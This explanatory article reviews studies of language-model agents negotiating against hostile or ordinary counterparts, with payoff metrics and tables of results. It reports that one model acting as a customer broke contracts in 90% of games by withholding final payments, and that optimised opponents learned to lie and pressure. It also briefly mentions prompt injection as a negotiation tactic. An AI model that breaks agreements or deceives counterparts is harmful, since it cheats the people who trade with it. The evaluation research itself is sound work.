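# How language-model agents fare against adversarial counterparts in negotiation and markets

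## Exploitation and provocation defined, and how they are measured

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text, to make the decisions in a task. The software around the model gives it a role and a goal. At each step, the software gives the model a record of events so far and carries out the action in its reply, until the task is over. Since 2023 researchers have used such agents to haggle over prices, divide sums of money, trade in simulated markets and draw up supply contracts. An agent's counterpart is the other party, which may be another agent or a person.

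Many of these experiments give neither side a hostile instruction. In others, the agent faces an adversarial counterpart, which has been instructed, optimised or given an incentive to gain at the agent's expense or to wreck the deal. The comparison is an ordinary partner, which may be cooperative, neutral or a typical model with no hostile instruction. Exploitation is a gain the counterpart makes through the agent's avoidable mistakes, such as a needless concession. Provocation is behaviour that leads the agent to retaliate, escalate or walk away from a deal that would have benefited it.

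### How an agent bargains

Bargaining agents usually take turns. On each turn the software shows the agent its private instructions, the rules and the history of the talks, and the agent replies with a message in ordinary language and a formal move. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the reply also includes a private scratchpad. In the paper's worked example, a buyer with a budget of $50 faces an asking price of $40. The buyer notes in the scratchpad that it can afford $40 but will try for less. It then tells the seller that $35 is all it can do, which is a bluff, and enters a formal bid of $35, which is a real commitment. The software deletes the scratchpad before the seller sees the turn.

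Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, built an earlier platform with much the same design, with separate fields for reasoning, message and proposed trade. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, allow three moves (offer, accept, reject) and count it as a violation if an agent retreats from its own last offer.

Only the formal moves bind the parties. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) points out that separating these moves from the talk makes payoffs much easier to compute, because nobody has to interpret the conversation to find out what the parties agreed. The talk still matters, because the parties can use it to plead, insult and make false claims. A counterpart may open with an extreme figure as an anchor, which pulls later offers towards it. It may also attempt prompt injection, which means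 planting text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

### One bargain, four endings

Suppose a buyer will pay at most $100 for an item that costs the seller $60. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst prices they can accept without being worse off than with no deal. Each side knows only its own. Any price between $60 and $100 leaves both better off than no sale. Negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement.

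A party's surplus is its gain from a deal, measured from its reservation price. If the buyer's reservation price is $100 and the seller's is $60, a sale at price *p* gives the buyer 100 − *p* and the seller *p* − 60, for a total of $40. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) expresses surplus as a share of that total, which for this buyer is (100 − *p*)/40.

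An outside option is what a party gets if it walks away. Here it is zero for both parties. Reservation prices depend on outside options. If another shop sold the same item for $90, the most a sensible buyer would pay this seller would fall to $90.

When both outside options are zero, a common benchmark is the price that splits the surplus equally, here $80. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) takes this benchmark from the Nash bargaining solution, the price that maximizes the product of the buyer's and seller's surpluses. That product, (100 − *p*)(*p* − 60), is largest at *p* = 80.

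| How the talks end | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at $80 | 20 | 20 |
| Sale at $95, under pressure from the seller | 5 | 35 |
| Sale at $110, after the seller misleads the buyer | −10 | 50 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

At $95 the buyer gets a worse share, but it is still $5 better off than if it had walked away. At $110 the deal leaves it $10 worse off than walking away. If the talks collapse, both sides lose a beneficial deal, and neither gets any of the $40. Exploitation produces worse shares and deals worse than walking away. The typical harm from provocation is a lost deal, although an agent can also lose one without being provoked if it holds out for too much.

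A buyer should walk away when the seller's lowest acceptable price, say $101, is above the buyer's limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore include episodes like this and count any agreement in them as an error.

An average surplus doesn't distinguish between these losses. A buyer that always settles at $90 averages a surplus of $10, and so does one that settles at $80 half the time and otherwise gets no deal. To tell such cases apart, Zhang and colleagues split the average share of the surplus into two factors, the rate at which an agent closes feasible deals and the share it keeps in the deals it closes. In their tests, GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, closed 52% of feasible deals and kept 36% of the surplus in those, or 19% overall. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) similarly points out that comparing final results can miss whether an agent concedes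 too readily, which invites exploitation, or presses too hard, which risks rejection.

### The payoff gap

The simplest measure of damage is the payoff gap, which is the agent's result against ordinary partners minus its result against an adversarial counterpart in the same task. A buyer whose payoff averages $20 with ordinary sellers and $5 with a hostile one has a payoff gap of $15.

The main weakness of this measure is that a stubborn counterpart lowers anyone's payoff. If the seller names $95 and never moves, a buyer with perfect judgement accepts, since $5 is better than nothing, and shows the same $15 gap without having made a mistake. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) describes such a bargainer as an "obstinate type" that demands the same price over time, and says other players can build a reputation for obstinacy by doing the same.

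The effect is easy to find in experiments. Liu and colleagues instructed a seller to refuse nearly all offers and scored buyers on a scale where 1 means the buyer keeps the whole surplus. Every buyer in their comparison scored close to zero or below. The best score, 0.117, came from a model they had trained to haggle. That model had scored 0.766 against a neutral seller, so the most successful buyer also had the largest payoff gap.

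*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for interpreting the gap. In its simulation, a supplier and a customer carry out a catering contract over eleven weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. The test used 180 generated contracts and two programmed customers, one that pays as long as the supplier keeps to the contract and one that never pays. The supplier was either one of three language models or a programmed reference player that honours the contract until it sees a breach and then stops. The first two columns of figures give the average profits, and the last gives the difference.

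| Supplier | Cooperative customer | Exploiting customer | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.9 | −19.6 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.7 | −11.4 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7 | 0.0 | 54.7 |
| Reference player | 49.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

A supplier can't earn anything from a customer that never pays, so the best possible result in the middle column is zero, which GPT-5.6 Sol achieved. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost money by spending on an unpaid order. The two models' payoff gaps are still about the same, partly because Gemini had earned less from the cooperative customer, so ranking the models by payoff gap would hide Gemini's avoidable loss, which is the more important difference. With the roles reversed, the reference player's payoff as a customer fell from 343.8 to 143.7 when the supplier turned exploitative, a gap of 200 that did not come from any error.

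A payoff gap also depends on how the agent does with the ordinary partner. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 366.1 from a cooperative supplier, more than the reference player did, by breaking the contract. It typically withheld the final payment once all the goods had arrived. This cheating widened its payoff gap but didn't make it any weaker against a dishonest supplier.

An ordinary partner may also be inept. Bianchi and colleagues observed GPT-4 offer a fair split and then, while correcting an impossible counter-proposal from GPT-3.5, offer away most of its own money. Both models are long out of date, but when two language models face each other, the result still mixes the agent's skill with the counterpart's quirks.

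### Two better signs of a mistake

One good sign of exploitation is that the agent accepted less than its outside option. A buyer with a $100 limit can always refuse to pay $110, however stubborn the seller is. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to agents that divide a joint surplus of 40. If the opponent takes more than 40, the agent must have ended up worse off than if it had refused.

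The test cannot detect a worse share, because a buyer that pays $99 still passes. Agents also make deals that fail it when no adversary is present. In negotiations between ordinary models, Sajja and colleagues found that 15.1% of the agreed contracts were not mutually beneficial, chiefly in settings with large random swings in prices and deliveries. A high rate of bad deals against a hostile counterpart therefore means little without the rate against ordinary partners for comparison.

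The other good sign is that the agent did worse than another bargainer did against the same counterpart. If one buyer pays a difficult seller $95 and another gets the same seller down to $85, the first has given up $10 that it could have kept. Researchers choose different bargainers for the comparison:

- *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) places nine language models in a small market with the same four kinds of programmed counterpart, next to the same three programmed rivals.
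- Zhang and colleagues run every agent through the same 1,800 scenarios. Program code makes the counterpart's decisions, and a language model only puts them into words. Because the code is known, the researchers can also calculate what an optimal bargainer would have earned.
- *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses a benchmark from economic theory, in which rational bargainers agree within two rounds whenever a deal can benefit both.
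- Sajja and colleagues call the shortfall from their reference player "regret". Against the customer that never pays, it was 19.6 for Claude Opus 5 and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Comparing an agent with other language models can understate how exploitable it is, because they may all share the same weakness. Comparing it with an optimal bargainer overstates the problem, because the optimal bargainer knows how the counterpart works and a real agent does not. Part of any shortfall therefore reflects missing information rather than poor judgement.

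A drop in surplus does not by itself show that an agent was exploited or provoked. Most agents in the tests by Zhang and colleagues earned their lowest surplus against a "hardball" counterpart. But the program more often gives that counterpart an aggressive stance, and aggressive counterparts concede less, so any bargainer would be expected to earn somewhat less against it.

### Where the hostility comes from

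Experimenters obtain adversarial counterparts in three ways, and the results answer different questions.

Researchers can tell the counterpart model to be hostile, usually by assigning it a persona, which is a character or manner such as begging or insulting. They can also write hard bargaining directly into a program. Using instructions is inexpensive and easy to repeat, and because only the instruction changes, a change in the agent's result must come from the counterpart's new behaviour. But hostility is not necessarily profitable. When Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4 to be cunning and to insult its opponent in a money-splitting game, it won 82% of the games that did not end in a tie. Its average payoff barely moved, because in some games the two sides failed to agree and both got nothing. A persona experiment may therefore measure provocation at least as much as exploitation.

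Researchers can optimise the counterpart to win. Wang and colleagues had software repeatedly rewrite an opponent's instructions and keep the versions that earned the most against one fixed agent. Nobody told the opponent to lie or apply pressure, but the search kept those tactics when they increased the opponent's earnings. The researchers then compared the optimised opponent with its earlier, unoptimised version. This method estimates how much damage a determined opponent can do to a particular agent, though the estimate is probably too low because a longer search might find something worse. The method does not measure how often the agent would meet such an opponent in practice.

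Experimenters can also give the counterpart only a goal, such as profit, in a setting where cheating helps it reach that goal, and observe what it does. In the main experiments by Sajja and colleagues, the models were instructed to maximise their utility and had no instruction to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, as a customer, still broke the contract with a cooperative supplier in 90% of its games. This arrangement is the closest of the three to ordinary commerce, but it is also the hardest to control. The experimenter cannot set how hostile the counterpart will be, so an agent may do well only because its counterpart was bad at cheating.

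### What each design can isolate

Two-party price talks with a fixed counterpart offer the most control, because the researcher can change one instruction or one agent and keep everything else constant. Group negotiations with a hidden saboteur can also test whether agents detect an adversary. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) tests separately whether agents recognise a covert adversary from earlier rounds and whether they use that knowledge when they negotiate. With several parties, however, it is harder to trace a bad agreement to one agent's error.

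Repeated games can isolate retaliation and forgiveness, because researchers can see how a betrayal in one round changes play in the next. Refusing a mildly beneficial offer in one round may also teach the counterpart to make a better one later, so researchers have to judge the loss from a refused deal over the whole series.

In experiments with lying sellers, the researcher knows the true quality or cost of the goods. By comparing the results with those from an honest seller who asks the same price, the researcher can tell whether the agent was deceived or bargained badly. Simulated marketplaces let the agent choose among several traders, so researchers can test whether competition protects it from a manipulative one. However, so much happens at once in these marketplaces that the cause of a particular loss is often unclear.

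Business contests between models rank agents under richer conditions, but an agent's rank depends on its rivals' skill as well as its own. Only trials with people show how humans press an agent when they have something to gain. People differ from one another and cannot be reset between runs, so these trials need many participants to compare two agents reliably.

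## How agents bargain with partners who are not hostile

When a deal would benefit both sides, current language-model agents nearly always reach one. Zhang and colleagues' TERMS-Bench set agents against a programmed counterpart, and twelve of the thirteen models closed more than 93% of the feasible deals. Those twelve kept between 52% and 69% of the available surplus and lost the rest mostly through poor terms rather than missed deals. A simple program that moved 30% of the way towards its reservation price with each offer kept 39%. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed the most deals, 99.9%, but kept the smallest share of the surplus among the twelve. One in six counterparts was a hardball type, so the averages probably understate slightly what the models achieve with ordinary partners.

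### Strong and weak agents in a consumer market

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models buy and sell 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Every model played both roles against every other model and against itself. Both agents knew the retail price. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget. The researchers instructed the seller to maximise profit without selling below cost, and the buyer to get the lowest price it could without exceeding its budget. They ran each product with five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and capped talks at 30 rounds.

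To measure the cost of using a weak agent, the study compared 39 negotiations that all seven pairings below had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
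| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

A weak seller cost its owner far more than a weak buyer did. The last column understates the harm to sellers because it measures their revenue. Their costs did not change, so their profits fell by a larger percentage. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so real estate dominates the dollar figures.

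Some agents also exceeded their budgets or sold below cost. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and 7.9% as a seller, and GPT-3.5 in 6.3% and 5.8%. The other seven models stayed below 5% as buyers and below 2.2% as sellers. Most sellers sold below cost more often when the buyer's budget was below the wholesale cost. Buyers that could not pay more thus pressured some sellers into losses without any hostile intent.

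When the budget was at or above the retail price, no buyer exceeded it, but some agreed to pay more than retail. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked early on what the buyer could spend, and the buyer told it, despite an instruction not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The seller then quoted a price close to that figure and the buyer accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay in this way. The sellers had a profit goal but no instruction to exploit careless buyers.

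Buyers with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points higher at the most favourable budget level than at the least favourable one. Some of that difference may not come from harder bargaining, since a buyer with a low budget can only close a deal at a low price.

Weaker buyers with low budgets often kept asking for reductions after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the 30 rounds ran out. This wastes time and computing power, but it does less harm than a bad deal. If the budget is below the seller's cost, a deadlock ends without a purchase, just as a prompt refusal would have.

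All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the two with the worst records were already weak when the researchers tested them. The rates of broken limits therefore show how past models behaved.

### Concessions that nobody demanded

Agents also make concessions when the other side applies no pressure. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* used a three-player trading game in which the players cannot talk. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has its own private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. On its turn, a player offers some chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accept or refuse.

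The researchers compared 216 people, who could receive their gains in cash, with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also wrote a Bayesian agent, a program that assigns a probability to every set of values the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. When another player accepts or refuses an offer, the program rules out any values that would have made that response irrational.

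In the three-colour version of the game, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62% of the highest possible joint gain and groups of people 59%. Across versions, the Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42% to 45%. GPT-4o and the human players got similar results but traded very differently. People mostly offered one chip for one. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often refused. The language models tended to offer more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and they proposed more trades that would have left them worse off. For example, a player that values red chips at $0.40 and blue chips at $0.60 loses $0.20 by giving two red chips for one blue.

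Other language models usually accepted these offers. Later, an agent could not make a better trade because it had already given away the chips it needed.

Each kind of agent played only against its own kind, which limits what the game can show about exploitation. When one GPT-4o agent made a generous offer to another, the gain stayed within the group. A Bayesian agent might have taken the same offer and given nothing back.

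Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found one-sided concessions in price talks too. They had four small OpenAI models each negotiate the price of a house with a copy of itself, then compared the results with those of people who had bargained over the same house in an earlier experiment. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no surplus. Sellers running on three of the four models often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions.

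The researchers then varied each side's time pressure and its alternatives to the deal, but the models mostly ignored these changes. When it had details of the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at $235,000 in four of the six scenarios, including one in which the buyer had the stronger position. In that scenario the buyer conceded everything, so the softness is not limited to one role. These were small models, and the results are weak evidence about today's best ones.

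### Compared with a rational bargainer

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* tests newer models on a harder task. A retailer and a supplier agree on a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. The supplier makes each unit for $30, and the retailer sells it for $60. Only the retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The supplier earns *T* − 30*q*, and the retailer earns its expected sales revenue minus *T*. With high demand, an order of 80 units costs the supplier $2,400 to make and brings the retailer about $4,560 on average, so any payment between those figures benefits both.

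The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side always makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other side's moves. In the main test, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in a total of 2,160 negotiations, with each model playing both roles. They reached a deal in 98.9% of the negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit.

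The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the benchmark. The rules multiplied each side's profit by a patience factor for every extra round. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first. After this adjustment, the agents achieved 66.2% of the possible profit and the benchmark achieved 96.4%. But a round takes a language model only seconds, so a real firm might lose very little by waiting. The strongest models took the most rounds and achieved the most profit before the adjustment.

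How the agents divided the surplus matters more for exploitation. Under the benchmark, a patient supplier facing an impatient retailer keeps about 87% of the surplus, but in the experiment it kept about 60%. A patient retailer facing an impatient supplier should have kept about 91% but kept 71%. All nine models split the surplus more evenly than the benchmark predicts, so the side with the stronger position gave up much of its advantage.

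When different models from the same company negotiated, the stronger one had an advantage. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. Stronger models also did better when Anthropic had agents trade its employees' belongings. Across companies, general ability was a poor predictor of results. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the test, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the best OpenAI and Google models, which had not been told to be aggressive.

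### Knowing what the partner wants

An agent might concede too much because it misjudges the other side. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with a car sale that had ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had its own private weights for the terms. A skilled seller who knows that the buyer cares most about the warranty can grant it and ask for a higher price in return.

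The researchers gave neither agent, one agent or both agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They scored each agent's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal contract). The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
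| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044, each with a standard error of about 0.02. The seller's loss could be due to chance, though the buyer's gain is less likely to be. There is no evidence that the list helped the seller.

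The agents had understood the list. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract beliefs about the partner from each agent's written reasoning. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of the informed buyers' stated beliefs correctly named one of the seller's top five priorities and what the seller wanted on it. Informed sellers were slower to identify the buyer's priorities, but they also did much better than uninformed sellers.

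The failure came in the next step. The researchers looked at every turn in which an agent moved its offer towards something it believed the partner wanted. They then checked whether the same offer also improved the terms that mattered most to the agent itself, with the measure

*g* = (1/*K*) Σ sign(*θₖ*) · Δ*ₖ*

Here *θₖ* are the agent's *K* largest weights and Δ*ₖ* is the change in its offer on each of those terms. In a good trade, *g* is positive because the agent gets something for its concession. On these turns *g* was typically near zero or negative. Sellers gave buyers the model or interior the buyers wanted, then settled at almost the same price as when the buyer had conceded the point.

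In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the opening price predicted the final price much better than the weight either side placed on price. This is consistent with anchoring, but it does not prove that the opening price caused the result, because the agents chose their own opening prices. Testing that would require an experiment that assigns opening prices at random.

As a remedy, Cosentino and colleagues also tried having both agents write down, before each offer, one thing to give and one thing to ask for in return. Among informed agents, the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the agreements were no more efficient. The agents could write a sensible exchange for one turn, but their exchanges did not form a plan across turns.

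Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness in newer models. In talks over a single price, they gave agents the exact probabilities for the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and bargaining stance, given its behaviour so far. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and an optimal bargainer, and 18% for Grok 4.20. When the researchers revealed the true values instead, both models closed essentially the whole gap, but GPT-4o-mini barely improved. Strong models can evidently use a known price limit but have more trouble acting on probabilities. Qwen3-235B had trouble trading one term against another.

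### When any agreement is a mistake

In TERMS-Bench, 600 of each model's episodes, a third of the total, have no price that both sides could accept. Twelve of the thirteen models never made a deal in these episodes, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one (0.17%). In a second version with price data from Amazon, none of the eleven models tested made such a deal.

This is a much better record than in the consumer market, but the task is also easier. The program on the other side never crosses its own limit, so a false agreement happens only if the model crosses its own limit and keeps conceding until it reaches the program's. In the consumer market, either agent could cross its limit. GLM-5.1 did offer prices beyond its limit in some TERMS-Bench episodes where no deal was possible, but the two limits were far enough apart to prevent a bad deal. The models also differed in how often they recognised that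 no deal was possible and ended the talks themselves.

Agents made more mistakes when they had to calculate what a deal was worth than when they only had to check an offer against one number. GPT-4o-mini made no false agreements in the basic test, but when Zhang and colleagues had it work out its profit from resale value, costs and lot size, 32.6% of its deals lost money.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the same model accepted loss-making contracts in 36.2% of its negotiations, although it was instructed to reject them. The rate was 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three strongest models made no such deals when they played against themselves. Most of the errors came from retailers that paid more than they could expect to earn from sales. A retailer has to estimate uncertain demand to calculate its expected earnings, while a supplier only has to multiply its unit cost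 by the quantity.

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were also the two oldest of the nine models and the only two without a reasoning phase before they answer, so the test cannot show which of these differences mattered.

### Does training for agreeableness cause early concessions?

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. A known side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* suggests that the same training may lead agents to concede too early or to accept the other side's view of what is fair. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* similarly proposes that the generous chip trades come from training on cooperative conversations.

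The concessions are well documented, and so is one effect of tone. In TERMS-Bench, where the messages have no effect on the counterpart's prices, some counterparts use wording that reflects how accommodating or aggressive they are, while others' wording reveals little. All thirteen models kept less of the surplus when the wording was revealing, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear for nine. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly messages lead agents to concede too much, while pressure makes them bargain erratically. The effect was smaller for every model they retested with Amazon prices, where the agents could see a public reference price for the product.

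The link to training is conjecture, because no experiment described here changed how a model was trained to see whether its concessions changed. A model may instead concede because it learned from human writing that equal shares are fair, or because it avoids risk when it gets no feedback on its results during the game. Some of the bad offers could also be miscalculations. Players in the chip game could not talk, so if agreeableness caused their generous trades, it must affect an agent's choices as well as how it talks.

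The supply-chain results count against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which this kind of training favours buyers everywhere. When each model bargained with itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. But these figures don't rule out agreeableness in general, because two equally agreeable agents would make concessions to each other, and the split would show only which role had conceded more. A proper test would train one copy of a base model to be agreeable and another without that goal, then have each bargain with the same counterpart.

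## Counterparts told to beg, insult, refuse or show anger

Liu and colleagues had the same buyers negotiate with four versions of a seller of consumer goods. The neutral seller had only the rules and the goal of getting a high price. The other three also had a persona. One acted desperate and begged at every turn, one used insults and threats, and one refused almost every offer while praising its own position.

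Each buyer negotiated four times over each of 128 Amazon products, for at most six rounds. All four sellers ran on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba. A buyer's score for a deal was

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

where *B* is the buyer's budget, *P* the price and *C* the seller's cost. For one bottle of cologne, the buyer had $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, so a price of $30 scored 26/32.76, or about 0.79. Paying the full $56 scored zero, and so did leaving without a deal. If the buyer offered more than its budget or broke the required format, the software stopped the talks and scored them −1. When the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, any deal would score below zero.

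The table gives the average scores, with the change from the neutral seller in brackets. The last column shows results for a neutral seller running on GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than Qwen3-30B.

| Buyer | Neutral | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding | Neutral, on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained to haggle | 0.766 | 0.695 (−9%) | 0.499 (−35%) | 0.117 (−85%) | 0.408 (−47%) |
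| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 (−5%) | 0.126 (−69%) | −0.001 (−100%) | 0.182 (−55%) |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.342 | 0.290 (−15%) | 0.067 (−80%) | −0.069 (−120%) | 0.106 (−69%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.324 | 0.283 (−13%) | 0.073 (−78%) | −0.019 (−106%) | 0.122 (−62%) |

The GPT-5.4 figures in the paper's appendix differ from those in its main text. The appendix gives 0.227 against the insulting seller, a fall of 44%, and 0.026 against the unyielding one. Its standard errors are consistent with about 256 negotiations instead of the usual 512, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs. In both sets, insults lowered GPT-5.4's results far more than begging did.

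### How the researchers trained the best buyer

The buyer in the first row started as an ordinary copy of Qwen3-30B, which scored only 0.013 against the neutral seller. Liu and colleagues had it practise on 802 other products against a neutral seller running on the same model. At each training step, it negotiated eight times over each of 64 products. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compared each attempt's score with the average of the eight and made the replies from the better attempts more likely. Nobody showed the buyer examples of good haggling or rated its messages. The seller did not learn, and the software intercepted any seller replies that went below cost, so the buyer could not profit from them.

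The buyer's behaviour changed several times over about 60 training steps, or some 30,000 negotiations. It first learned to open with much lower offers, and by steps 12 to 20 these were so low that many talks ended in deadlock. It then raised its opening offers somewhat and reached more deals. From step 30 it lowered them again but still reached agreement in about 90% of talks. In the cologne example, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and went to its $56 limit on its second turn. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, which it called its best offer, and got the cologne at that price.

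Liu and colleagues credit the late improvement to persuasion. Their transcripts show more forceful language, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the wording from that of the offers, which it could have done by sending the seller the same offers in plain language. The buyer may also have learned the habits of one seller model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the buyer also scored more than twice as much as any other buyer against the GPT-5.4 seller, which was not used in its training.

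### Lost deals and worse prices

A lower score can come from fewer deals or a smaller share of the surplus in each. The appendix reports how many talks ended in a deal.

| Buyer | Neutral | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained to haggle | 92.0% | 76.6% | 73.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 91.8% | 89.3% | 63.7% | 6.6% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 91.2% | 83.4% | 63.3% | 8.0% |
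| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 91.8% | 82.6% | 58.4% | 3.7% |

Dividing a buyer's average score by its deal rate gives its rough share of the surplus per deal. The paper also reports this share, but its figures for the hostile tests are inconsistent with the scores and deal rates. The shares below therefore come from the division, with penalties for offers over budget added back.

Liu and colleagues write that the reasoning models showed "artificial empathy" towards the begging seller, meaning that they made concessions out of simulated sympathy. Their evidence is that these models kept only a limited part of the surplus, but the models had kept little of it with the neutral seller too. GPT-5.4's score fell by only 0.022, less than the standard error of the difference (about 0.027). Kimi and DeepSeek had clearer losses, of about two standard errors. But more than half of each loss came from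 talks that ended without a deal, and a buyer that pitied the seller would be expected to pay more rather than leave.

When sellers begged, the trained buyer lost a larger part of its score than GPT-5.4 did, entirely because it missed deals. Its share of the deals it closed rose from about 0.83 to 0.91. The sellers may have conceded more, or the average may have risen because the harder bargains ended without a deal.

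GPT-5.4 closed 31% fewer deals with the insulting seller. If the appendix's score is right, its share of the surplus in the deals it closed fell from about 0.44 to 0.36, and missed deals caused most of its loss. If the main text's score is right, that share fell to about 0.20, and worse prices caused most of the loss. Kimi and DeepSeek, for which the two sets of figures agree, lost more from worse prices than from missed deals. Both kept only about 0.15 of the surplus in the deals they closed, down from more than 0.35.

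Most talks with the unyielding seller collapsed, and a buyer that walks away every time scores near zero. But the trained buyer closed 40% of its talks, so some deals were available. This suggests that the other buyers missed good deals, although the trained buyer had practised for thousands of rounds against the same underlying model and may have learned which offers it would accept.

Offers above the buyer's own budget are a clearer sign of a mistake. GPT-5.4 made none against any seller. Kimi made them in 0.2% of talks with the neutral seller, 2.2% with the insulting one and 4.9% with the unyielding one. For Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, the rates with those sellers were 16%, 37% and 52%, and the rate with the begging seller was 10%. Weaker buyers made more of these errors when the seller insulted them or constantly refused, but not when it begged.

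### Most hostile sellers earned less

In a completed deal, the buyer's and seller's shares of the surplus add up to one. The seller's average share, counting failed talks as zero, is therefore roughly the deal rate minus the buyer's score, again with penalties added back. Liu and colleagues do not report this figure, but their appendix contains enough data to estimate it.

| Seller | Seller's take from GPT-5.4 | Seller's take from the trained buyer |
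|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Begging | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Insulting | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Unyielding | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Neutral, on GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.34 |

None of the personas earned the seller more than a neutral manner did against GPT-5.4, Kimi or DeepSeek. Using the main text's lower score for GPT-5.4 would raise the insulting seller's take only to 0.51. These sellers hurt the buyer mainly by making deals fail, and they hurt themselves as well. Against the trained buyer, insults and refusals did earn the seller more than a neutral manner, probably because a neutral seller earned so little from that buyer that it had little to lose.

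The GPT-5.4 seller earned the most from both buyers, though it had no hostile instruction. The GPT-5.4 buyer closed as many deals with it as with the neutral Qwen3-30B seller but kept less than half as much of the surplus. Begging by the seller reduced that buyer's surplus far less than the change of model did, and the trained buyer lost more to the GPT-5.4 seller than to the insulting one. A polite and skilled counterpart can therefore cost a buyer more than an abusive one. No test gave the GPT-5.4 seller a hostile persona.

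### Begging in earlier experiments

Begging looked much more effective in a 2024 study by Bianchi and colleagues. In their game, one player holds $100 and the two negotiate a split over several turns. If they cannot agree, both get nothing. The first player was always GPT-4 with no persona. The second was also GPT-4, with either no persona, instructions to fake desperation and beg, or instructions to be cunning and insulting. Each pairing played 80 games.

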